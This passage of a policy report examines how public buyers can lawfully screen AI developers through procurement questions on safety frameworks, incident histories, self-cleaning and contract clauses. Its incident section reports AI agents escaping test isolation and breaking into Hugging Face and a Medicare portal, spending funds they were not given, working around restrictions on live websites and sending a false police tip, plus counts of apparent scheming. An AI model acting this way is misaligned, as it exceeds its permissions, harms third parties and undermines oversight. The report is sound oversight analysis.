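| Has METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed your models? | Arguable | Likely unlawful | Likely unlawful | Likely unlawful |
| Will you stop training above a risk threshold? | Likely unlawful | Likely unlawful | Likely unlawful | Likely unlawful |

The question about a failed contract is legally the safest, because poor performance on public contracts is a recognised reason to remove a supplier in all four columns. But few AI developers will have lost a government contract this way, so the question would filter out hardly any. The question about testing is nearly as safe, since a buyer can plausibly argue that a supplier unable to find dangerous behaviour in its model lacks a technical ability the contract needs. That argument is strong for an assistant with access to case files but weaker for a spelling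 checker.

Buyers can arguably ask about serious incidents, but this is not certain because a "serious incident" is not itself an exclusion ground. The buyer has to connect the incident to misconduct, a failed contract or the developer's ability to do this job. The UK planning questionnaire asked about significant security incidents over three years, which suggests UK officials were comfortable with a similar question. However, a leak of customer data is obviously relevant to a contract for handling government data, while the link is looser for an agent that misbehaved during the developer's own research.

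The safety framework question is hardest to justify in the EU because of the rule against criteria based on general corporate policy. The US has no such explicit rule, but an agency would have to show that it needed the document, not just the testing.

If the question names METR, a developer that used an equally good evaluator would fail, and UK and EU rules on qualifications and certificates generally require buyers to accept equivalents. A US agency might defend the question if it prepared the written justification for a qualification requirement, but it would still have to let other developers show in time that they qualify.

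The promise to stop training is the hardest requirement to defend. It concerns models that don't exist yet and that the agency may never use. An assistant that drafts letters works equally well whether or not its developer goes on to train something more dangerous.

### Narrowing a question to the purchase

A buyer can save most of the doubtful questions by asking about the model it is buying instead of the company as a whole.

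| Company-wide question | Narrower version | Verdict in the EU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do you have a safety framework? | What written procedure do you use to test models of the kind you would supply, and who can stop a release? | Likely unlawful, then likely lawful |
| Have you had a serious incident in 24 months? | In the past 24 months, has a model you would supply, or an earlier version, acted without permission while handling a customer's data? What did you change? | Arguable, then likely lawful |
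| Will you stop training above a risk threshold? | Will you withhold from us any update that exceeds your own risk limits? | Likely unlawful, then likely lawful as a contract condition |

The first two changes lose the buyer little information. A developer with a good framework can describe the relevant part of it, while one that ignores its framework will struggle to name a release that was stopped and who stopped it. The buyer may learn more from these answers than from a "yes".

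The third change greatly weakens the promise. The narrower version protects the agency from a dangerous update, but the developer remains free to train the model, use it internally and sell it to everyone else. Procurement law lets a buyer protect its own purchase but gives it much less room to protect the public from a developer's other models, which is where many of the gravest risks from advanced AI would arise.

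Buyers can also narrow a question too far. A question about only the test results of one model version is an award question and belongs in the RFP, where EU law explicitly allows criteria on the specific process of producing what the buyer is purchasing.

### Self-cleaning

A supplier with a bad record can often avoid exclusion by showing that it has put things right, which EU lawyers call "self-cleaning". Under Article 57 of the directive, the supplier must prove that it has paid or agreed to pay compensation for any damage, explained the facts fully by cooperating with investigators, and taken concrete technical, organisational and staffing measures to prevent a repeat. The buyer weighs these steps against the gravity of the misconduct and must give reasons if it finds them insufficient.

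The UK version is looser. Buyers may consider whether the supplier took the matter seriously, what it changed, how much time has passed, and whether it has promised access so that others can check the changes. In the United States, the rewritten Part 9 lists 17 factors for officials deciding whether to debar a contractor (bar it from federal contracts), including whether the contractor reported the problem in good time, investigated it fully and disciplined those responsible. Debarment is meant to protect the government, not to punish, so officials judge whether the contractor is responsible now.

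Suppose a developer's agent broke into a hospital's database eight months before the RFQ. If the developer had told the hospital the same day, paid for the damage and restricted its agents' access, an EU or UK buyer would probably have to let it compete. If it had waited five months and then blamed the hospital, the buyer could much more easily defend excluding it. A question about past incidents therefore mainly tests how developers responded to them.

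The old remedies don't fully suit AI because lawmakers wrote them with bribery and fraud in mind, where a company can dismiss the guilty managers and retrain the rest. A developer may not know exactly why its model misbehaved, and may be unable to prove that the next version won't do the same. Officials would have to decide how much proof of prevention is enough when the technology doesn't allow certainty.

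The EU also limits exclusion for misconduct to three years from the event. The UK uses three years too, but generally counts from when the buyer knew or should have known about the event. A question covering the past 24 months stays within both limits.

### When the bidder did not train the model

These rules apply first to the bidder, even when it is a reseller. In the imagined purchase, the cloud company, the integrator and the small software firm would each answer for themselves, and two of them may never have tested a frontier model for anything beyond their own product.

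Buyers can still screen the developer, but the law requires an extra step. In the EU, a bidder that lacks some ability may rely on another company that has it. The bidder must prove that the other company will make its resources available, and the buyer must check that company against the relevant criteria and for exclusion grounds. If the company fails the criteria, the bidder must replace it. UK law has similar rules for "associated persons", which is why Google's AI developer appears in the award notice for the planning tool.

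The buyer's questions determine whether the developer gets checked. If the buyer asks only about finished projects, an integrator can qualify alone and the developer is not checked. Most resellers would have to rely on the developer to pass if the buyer asked how the supplier tests models before release.

This doesn't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer may not know the reseller exists, so it won't sign a commitment to help. A buyer would have to accept the reseller's own tests or effectively bar such models. Barring them might be hard to justify if the reseller had tested the model well.

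Federal officials in the United States normally let the main contractor judge its subcontractors. Under the rewritten Part 9, they can ask for written evidence, and they can assess a subcontractor directly when that is in the government's interest, such as for medical supplies, urgent needs or substantial subcontracting. An assistant whose main component comes from another company would seem to involve substantial subcontracting.

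### Passing duties down by contract

GSA reaches the companies behind a bidder another way, through its contract clause for large language models, GSAR 552.239-7001, which took effect on 19 October 2026. Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) sets out the contractor's main duties. The contractor must use best efforts to carry out due diligence in choosing and overseeing subcontractors. It must also notify the government within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause, and pass the clause down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or run the model. It shows compliance through those subcontracts, subcontractors' attestations and records of its due diligence.

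The clause also covers changes after the purchase, which a questionnaire can't cover. A contractor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government may run its own automated tests for safety, bias and truthfulness, and it may suspend use of the model at any time.

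But the clause mainly protects government data, which limits whom it covers. An earlier draft, which PubKGroup summarised, gave separate duties to four roles, including the model's developer. GSA dropped those roles, and the final text counts a company as a subcontractor only if it handles government data. An executive at the chip maker Nvidia had argued for this over the summer, writing that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

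The clause should apply to a developer that runs its model on its own servers and receives officials' prompts, but it probably doesn't apply when a cloud company hosts the model and the developer never sees the prompts. Yet the developer's testing matters just as much in the second case.

The 72-hour duty is also limited to violations of the clause, so a contractor would not have to report that the same model had broken into another customer's system unless the incident also violated the contractor's duties to the government.

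| | Qualification questionnaire | GSA's clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When it applies | Before bids | After award, for the life of the contract |
| Who answers | The bidder, and the developer if the bidder relies on it | The contractor and subcontractors that handle government data |
| What it covers | Whatever the buyer may lawfully ask | Mostly data protection, plus notice of weaker guardrails |
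| Consequence of a bad answer or breach | Loss of the chance to bid | Contract remedies, including suspension of the model |

The clause does not keep out a developer with poor safety practices if its reseller is willing to sign. The questionnaire can exclude such a developer, but its answers start to go out of date as soon as the supplier sends them. The two would work better together. The state agency could copy the clause's due diligence duty into its own contract and ask each reseller, at the RFQ stage, for the due diligence it has already done on the developer, which would help identify resellers that had asked the developer nothing.

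Private buyers face few of these limits. A bank or a hospital chain can refuse a developer because it has no safety framework, because METR has never reviewed its models, or because it won't promise to stop training at a risk threshold. The buyer mostly has to avoid breaking competition and discrimination law, and it doesn't need to give a rejected supplier reasons or a chance to self-clean. Private buyers can therefore insist on satisfactory answers to the broadest safety questions more easily than governments can, if they are willing to lose a supplier.

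## Questions about safety frameworks

As of late 2026, asking developers whether they have a safety framework filters out very few of them, because nearly every large Western developer has one and the law now requires most of them to. The promises in these frameworks vary much more, so a buyer learns more by asking what a developer has promised, and more still by asking whether it kept those promises.

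### What a framework contains

Developers give their safety frameworks different names, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. They all work roughly as a set of if-then rules. The developer picks a few dangers, decides how capable a model would have to be to pose them, tests for that level, and promises certain safeguards if a model reaches it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assesses twelve of these documents. Several developers have since rewritten theirs.

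Most frameworks cover two to four of these risks: cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model. Google DeepMind covers all four. Cohere leaves out nuclear weapons, radiological weapons and self-replicating AI, arguing that research on these dangers is still immature. No developer commits to a process for finding dangers that aren't on its list.

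A capability threshold is the point at which a model counts as dangerous. OpenAI has an unusually precise one, which applies when AI can deliver an improvement as large as the step from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and can sustain that pace for several months. Most developers use phrases like "meaningful uplift" without stating how much help counts as meaningful.

The framework should also state when the developer tests its models and how hard it tries to find out what they can do, because a careless test can miss a dangerous ability. Naver, a South Korean internet company, commits to testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Seven of the twelve developers barely mention how often they test.

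If a model reaches a threshold, the developer should apply safeguards against theft of the model, misuse by customers, and loss of control, meaning the model acts against its developer's wishes. Developers tend to be most specific about preventing theft, probably because they can borrow from ordinary cybersecurity. Amazon spends nearly three pages on it and names its encryption standards, while xAI mentions only "appropriate information security standards". For loss of control, developers mostly describe research they hope to do.

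Senior executives usually decide whether a model is safe enough to release. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can decide without it. A board committee can review their decisions, and the board can reverse them.

A framework should also commit the developer to halt if its safeguards prove inadequate. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at its highest thresholds. Meta promises to stop too, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it could arguably carry on once a rival had released something equally dangerous. xAI says only that it "may" shut down a system temporarily. Anthropic used to promise to pause training in some circumstances, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

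The remaining questions are about the rules for changing the framework. Even a strict framework commits a developer to little if the developer can quietly rewrite its thresholds after a bad test result.

### Who has to have one

The first broad commitment to publish safety frameworks was voluntary. Companies made it to governments at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. Twelve followed through: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six others had still not published one at the time of Stelling and colleagues' study: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

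California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to have safety frameworks since 1 January 2026. It applies to a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires such a company to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and risks from models it uses only internally. The company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results with each new model. SB 53 also requires developers to report certain serious incidents.

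According to a California State Assembly analysis, the law sets no particular standards for what developers disclose in their frameworks and only requires them to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A Georgetown University policy analyst quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) said the companies covered were "basically already doing these things".

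There is a reasonable case for this light approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be. Until it does, a buyer can't assume that a framework is demanding just because it complies with the law.

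New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Lawmakers amended it in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, with the same revenue threshold. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois has passed a third law, whose framework duties start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

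In the EU, the AI Act places safety duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. They can show compliance by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, whose safety chapter requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not listed, but developers that don't sign must still show compliance by other means.

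Asking whether a developer has signed the Code would be a poor way to screen bidders. The Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few developers with the most advanced models, yet the 21 companies that signed the whole Code include Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company. A buyer that gave points for signing would reward some companies for accepting duties that don't apply to them. It would also give no points to Meta, which didn't sign, even if Meta met the same legal duties another way.

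Asking whether a framework exists has a similar problem. All the large American developers would pass, while small developers and some Chinese ones might fail. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published frameworks when Stelling and colleagues checked. In the state agency's purchase, the question might exclude only the small software firm, and only if it had built its product on a model from one of these developers. An EU buyer would probably also break procurement law by excluding a supplier for lacking a framework.

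### How the documents compare

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, a developer got between 0%, for not mentioning the subject, and 100%, for an exemplary commitment. "We will" earned more than "we may consider". One or two researchers gave the first scores and two more reviewed them. The criteria carry different weights within four equally weighted areas, two of which appear here alongside the overall score:

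| Developer | Overall | Safeguards and monitoring | Governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 8% | 18% |
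| Cohere | 8% | 12% | 7% |

The low scores partly reflect a very demanding benchmark, which the researchers call aspirational. But a developer that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, so most developers could score much higher without devising new commitments.

A buyer could turn these scores into a shortlist, but the result would depend heavily on the pass mark. Nine developers would pass at 15%, five at 20% and two at 30%. There is no obvious reason to choose one of these marks over another.

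The ranking also depends on what the grader measures. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework is more explicit about how disasters could unfold, while Google DeepMind's uses more discretionary wording. AI Lab Watch, which graded safety practices more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues worked, helped G42 write the framework that came third, which is a possible conflict of interest. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so a buyer can check them.

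METR has compared the common elements of safety frameworks. Its comparison could help an official choose questions, but it couldn't show whom to exclude because it doesn't score the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. It still described the frameworks as having "weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules on who decides.

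The agency's five officials could not repeat the work of Stelling and colleagues, who read over 100 pages of frameworks and wrote more than 100,000 words explaining their scores. The agency would do better to use published grades as background and ask a few questions whose answers its officials can judge.

### Four questions of rising difficulty

The agency could put these four questions to each developer, or to a reseller answering on a developer's behalf:

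| Question | Good answer | Evasive answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Do you have a written safety framework that covers the model we would use? | The current version, with the part that applies to this model | A page of ethical principles |
| 2. What capability thresholds does it set, and what safeguards must follow? | "If the model passes this test, we add these protections before release" | "We apply appropriate mitigations to severe risks" |
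| 3. Did you follow it for your latest release? | Test dates and results, who approved the release and why, and any outside review | "We are fully committed to our framework" |
| 4. Will you tell us before you weaken it? | A promise of notice in the contract, and a list of past changes with reasons | "We update our framework regularly to reflect best practice" |

All twelve developers in the study would pass the first question. The question is still worth asking as an unscored request for the document, partly because some developers now have two. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026, according to the website TensorFeed. Stelling and colleagues considered Anthropic's voluntary policy more comprehensive than its compliance framework. A developer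 could therefore describe its more ambitious document to a buyer when only the other one binds it under California law, so the buyer should ask which document each promise comes from.

The second question separates developers better, although how many pass depends on how strictly officials mark it. The three developers with the clearest written thresholds had different weaknesses when they set out the safeguards that those thresholds require:

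| Developer | Capability thresholds | Required security against theft | Required protection against misuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 50% | Below 50% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 10% | 75% |
| Meta | 50% | 75% | 10% |

If the agency required at least 50% in all three columns, no developer would pass, because every other developer scored lower on thresholds, but at least these three would pass if it required 50% in only two. The second question is therefore unsuitable for pass/fail but works well as a scored question. The agency could also give more weight to the areas most relevant to its purchase. For an office assistant with access to case files, protection against misuse matters more than a plan for a stolen model.

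These scores come from 2025 texts, so officials would have to check them against the current versions. Checking a single question is manageable because an official without technical training can see whether a document pairs a named test result with a named safeguard.

The third question is about conduct, and it can't be fully answered from public documents for any developer. Developers covered by SB 53 should at least have the material to answer it, because the law requires them to summarise their risk assessments, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their frameworks. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must keep the unredacted version for five years, so a buyer could ask to read it in confidence.

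xAI would have struggled with this question in July 2025, when it released Grok 4 without a model card (the usual report on a model's tests) despite having committed to share evaluation results. OpenAI's answer might have been open to dispute in February 2026. Controlplane Labs, a critical blog, accused it of failing the first test of SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that OpenAI itself had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. That is a weak source for a serious accusation, and there appears to be no official finding either way. There also seems to be no systematic public review of how well developers have complied with SB 53.

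Companies' record on earlier promises gives some reason for doubt. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies had kept their voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on marking AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, and worst on securing their models against theft.

Officials also need to read the answers to the second and third questions together. Suppose one developer made ten precise promises and kept nine, while another promised only to "consider" safeguards and did so. A yes/no question about compliance would favour the second developer. The agency could avoid this by giving points for each specific promise a developer can show it kept, rather than for having broken none.

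The fourth question is how stable a developer's framework is. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision removed some numerical benchmarks from its thresholds and allowed the company to justify releasing a model by comparing its risks with those of competitors' models. xAI's 2025 revision replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either set of changes. Anthropic, by contrast, explained at length why it was giving up its commitment to pause unilaterally.

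Based on these episodes, Anthropic would pass the fourth question and the other two would fail. But the question tests whether a developer is open about changes, not whether the changes are good. The Future of Life Institute has urged Anthropic to reverse part of the same revision. A buyer that cares about the pause commitment would have to ask about it separately, and a public buyer would have trouble justifying that question legally.

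SB 53 has also made the easy version of the fourth question obsolete, because a covered developer that makes a material change to its framework must now publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Customers may not see that explanation until a month after the change, when the agency's staff may already be using a model released under the weaker rules. The agency should therefore ask for advance notice. It is unclear which developers, if any, would agree to that for a $7.2 million contract.

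### Good documents and bad conduct

A developer can write a good framework and still act recklessly. OpenAI's framework received the second-highest score in the study, but in November 2026 California sued the company, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). These are allegations, and they came well after the text that the researchers graded, but a buyer relying on the score would have had little warning. SB 53, California's law on frameworks, did not cover the hacking by OpenAI's models earlier that year (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

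Grades can also understate a developer's safety practice, since one with careful staff and cautious lawyers may do more than it publishes. But a company whose models are well behind the frontier can score well by promising strict safeguards for capabilities it doesn't expect to reach soon. Stelling and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why smaller developers sometimes outscore the leaders.

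This is a good argument against shortlisting developers on their documents alone, but the documents are still worth requesting because outsiders can compare a written promise with what happened, and sometimes enforce it. Under SB 53, a covered developer that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially misleading statement about following it, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Critics could accuse OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex largely because the company had published both its framework and its risk rating.

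These checks should become easier for outsiders once Illinois's law takes full effect. The law will require yearly independent audits of whether developers comply with their own standards, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). That requirement doesn't begin until 2028, so an agency buying now can't rely on it.

Only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53, so a buyer that discovers a broken promise can't recover anything under the law. The maximum penalty for one violation is also small for companies with revenue above $500 million. Losing the agency's contract would cost a developer $7.2 million a year in revenue, more than seven times that penalty. A buyer can therefore add pressure by copying the promises that matter to its purchase into the contract, with a right to suspend use of the model or end the contract if the developer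 breaks them.

However, enforcement makes vague promises safer for the developer. It is much easier to show that a company broke a promise to withhold a model until it passes a specific test than a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards. Audits against a developer's own framework have the same weakness. An RFQ can partly correct for this by awarding enough points for precise thresholds and safeguards that a vague framework could keep a developer off the shortlist.

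## Questions about incident histories

A developer's incident history shows how its models and staff have behaved, not just what its safety framework promises. But the number of recorded incidents depends heavily on how hard the developer looks for them and how many it publishes, so a buyer would do better to ask how the developer handled one or two incidents than to count them all.

### What counts as an incident

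There is no agreed definition of an AI incident. A buyer could rely on court findings, public databases, a developer's own disclosures or the reports that some laws require, and each source covers different events.

The narrowest definition is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or theft or alteration of them, that leads to death or injury
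- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if it shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If someone is in imminent danger, the developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority. Because the 15 days start at discovery, a developer that is slow to notice an incident can still meet the deadline. The duty covers smaller developers of frontier models, but the law sets penalties only for large ones.

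Few of the best-known incidents of 2026 injured anybody, so most would count only as deception, if they counted at all. In September, California's governor asked in *Executive Order N-9-26* for advice on widening the definition to include more cases of lost control.

Buyers generally can't read the incident reports that developers file under SB 53. The law exempts them from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services will release only anonymised totals, starting on 1 January 2027. The state may pass reports to "appropriate state agencies", so a Californian agency could ask for them, but officials must consider trade secrets and security before sharing them. Asking the developer is simpler, since the exemption doesn't stop a developer from showing a customer what it filed.

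The EU's definition is broader. Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must report such incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Code of Practice gives its signatories between two and 15 days to do so, depending on the harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the Code's deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm, and that an incident in which OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki with messages doesn't clearly fit either category. Buyers don't receive the EU reports either.

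Court findings are public and rest on evidence that both sides could contest, but they come late. In November, for example, California sued OpenAI, asking a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Florida had already sued OpenAI over harms to ChatGPT users (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). A buyer that counted only court findings would record nothing from either case until a court ruled, and probably nothing at all if OpenAI settled.

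Public databases are easy to search, but their entries vary a lot in quality. The OECD's incident monitor, for example, uses AI to summarise news stories. Its entry *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) is about a management decision to close a team, not something a model did. Another entry, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), mentions breaches at two other companies but adds that "no agents left OpenAI's network". That is misleading at best, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents ran commands on one of those companies' servers.

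Outsiders can also search for incidents themselves. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*, a secondary account, describes a review of more than 180,000 public transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026 that found 698 incidents of apparent scheming by AI models. Such transcripts often lack context, and users may have provoked the behaviour. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public data excludes sensitive records, such as an agent's written reasoning and browser history, that could help explain why an incident happened.

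Developers hold the records of incidents involving their models, so their disclosures can be the most detailed, but they choose what to disclose. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 24 incidents from public documents. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. None come from Google, Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer. These counts therefore don't measure how often each developer's models misbehave.

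### The record in 2026

OpenAI has since published a longer list, which by 16 October described 19 cases in which its models failed to follow instructions or did things nobody had authorised (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most happened in May or June, but OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, on 26 June, a model paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

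The best-known case is the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with weaker safeguards than its products have. Agents that should have been isolated reached the internet, shared information with one another and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected. Ten days after OpenAI's first account, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reported that OpenAI had found more affected organisations than it had initially disclosed.

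In June an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

OpenAI may have had many more incidents than the 19 on its list. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and then refused to give details of every incident it knew about. If those were the same kind of event as the 19, the company would have published less than a quarter of them. But the two figures may use different definitions,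 and no court has tested the allegation.

On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one July case, a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable", according to press reports.

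Much less is on record for other developers. Google, Meta, xAI and the main Chinese companies don't appear to publish lists like OpenAI's, so their known incidents tend to be ones that happened in public or that outsiders found. In July 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had left a database containing users' chat histories open to the internet. A buyer can't tell from public sources whether these companies have had fewer incidents of the kind OpenAI describes or have kept them private.

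### Why the counts mislead

Suppose the state agency asks each developer how many incidents it has had in the past 24 months and gives the most points for the lowest number.

Developer A has had 20 incidents and discloses 90% of them, so the agency sees 18. Developer B has had 60 and discloses 10%, so the agency sees six. B looks three times as safe as A, although it has had three times as many incidents. Scoring developers on disclosed incidents also gives A a reason to disclose less next time. Better monitoring can similarly make a developer look less safe, because a developer that checks everything its agents do will find incidents that a less careful one never notices.

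Even if both developers disclose every incident, the difference between their counts could be due to chance. Suppose their models do similar work in equal amounts, and A reports 12 incidents while B reports five. If the two were equally safe, each of the 17 incidents would be equally likely to happen at either developer, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 12 to five would occur about 14% of the time (a two-sided p-value of 0.14), so the agency could not rule out chance by the usual 5% standard. A split of 13 to four would only just meet that standard.

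That calculation assumes that incidents are independent. When one flaw can cause several incidents, luck plays a bigger part than the 14% figure suggests. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face also gained access to an application on Modal, a cloud platform, and to part of OpenAI's own research network. A developer could report that as one incident or as three.

The agency would also need to know how much each model is used. Suppose A's model has carried out a billion tasks with ten incidents, while B's has carried out ten million with one. A has ten times as many incidents as B but a tenth of the incident rate. Even if B had reported none, its true rate could plausibly be as high as three in ten million (the top of a 95% confidence range), which is 30 times A's. A rule that excluded any developer with an incident would therefore favour models that few people use.

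Developers don't usually publish the figures needed to work out such a rate, and it isn't obvious which figures to use. Many of the 2026 incidents happened while developers were training or testing models, so the number of customers has little bearing on them. A developer that runs many difficult hacking tests gives its models more opportunities to misbehave than one that runs none, although running such tests is good practice.

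### Injury rates in construction

Buyers of construction work have long screened contractors on injury rates, with far better data than AI buyers have. US employers share a legal definition of a recordable injury, such as one that needs more than first aid or keeps someone off work. They also know how many hours their staff have worked, so they can calculate the total recordable incident rate, which is the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 work hours, or roughly what 100 full-time workers work in a year.

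*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2021) examined whether the rate is a valid measure, using monthly records from ten construction companies over 15 years. The researchers fitted statistical models to each company's past rates and checked how well the models predicted later rates. They concluded that the rate was 96% to 98% random, and that it predicted future rates reasonably well only with at least 100 months of data. They found no association between the rate and deaths.

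The researchers also compare two imaginary contractors. One has seven injuries in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.4, and the other has 24 in 6 million hours, a rate of 0.8. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 0.69 to 2.95 for the first and 0.54 to 1.19 for the second, so a buyer could not tell which contractor was safer, even though the first's rate is nearly twice the second's. Hallowell and colleagues advise against using the rate as the main safety measure when prequalifying contractors.

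The study has some weaknesses. It reports a sample of 3.26 trillion work hours, which would take more than 100 million full-time workers, so the figure is probably a misprint for billions. All ten companies belonged to the alliance whose members paid for the research. The prediction test also followed each company over time, so it is weaker evidence about lasting differences between good and bad contractors. However, confidence ranges are wide in any data set when a buyer compares small numbers of events, and the published incident counts for AI developers are small.

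Contractors also leave injuries out of their records. Exponent (2023), an engineering consultancy, lists under-reporting among the injury rate's flaws, along with "case management", which can mean steering an injured worker towards treatment that keeps the injury off the record. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008), in *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting*, compared the injuries at 38 construction contractors with the companies' official logs. Contractors with a poor safety climate had left out 81% of the injuries they should have recorded, while those with a good one had left out 47%. If AI developers behave similarly, the least careful ones will have the most incomplete records. The study doesn't show whether contractors hid injuries to win work, but a buyer that selects on the rate gives them another reason to hide them.

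*Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments* (Oguz Erkal and Hallowell, 2023) proposes assessing the controls on high-energy hazards, which are the most likely to kill, instead of looking at injuries. An AI buyer could similarly examine how a developer finds and handles incidents.

### Five questions about a single incident

Instead of asking for a total, the agency could choose a few incidents and ask the same questions about each:

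1. When did it begin, when did anyone at the company first see a sign of it, and when did you recognise it as an incident?
2. When did you tell the people or organisations affected?
3. What caused it, and has anyone outside the company checked that explanation?
4. What did you change, and has anything similar happened since?
5. Who made it public: you, the victim or somebody else?

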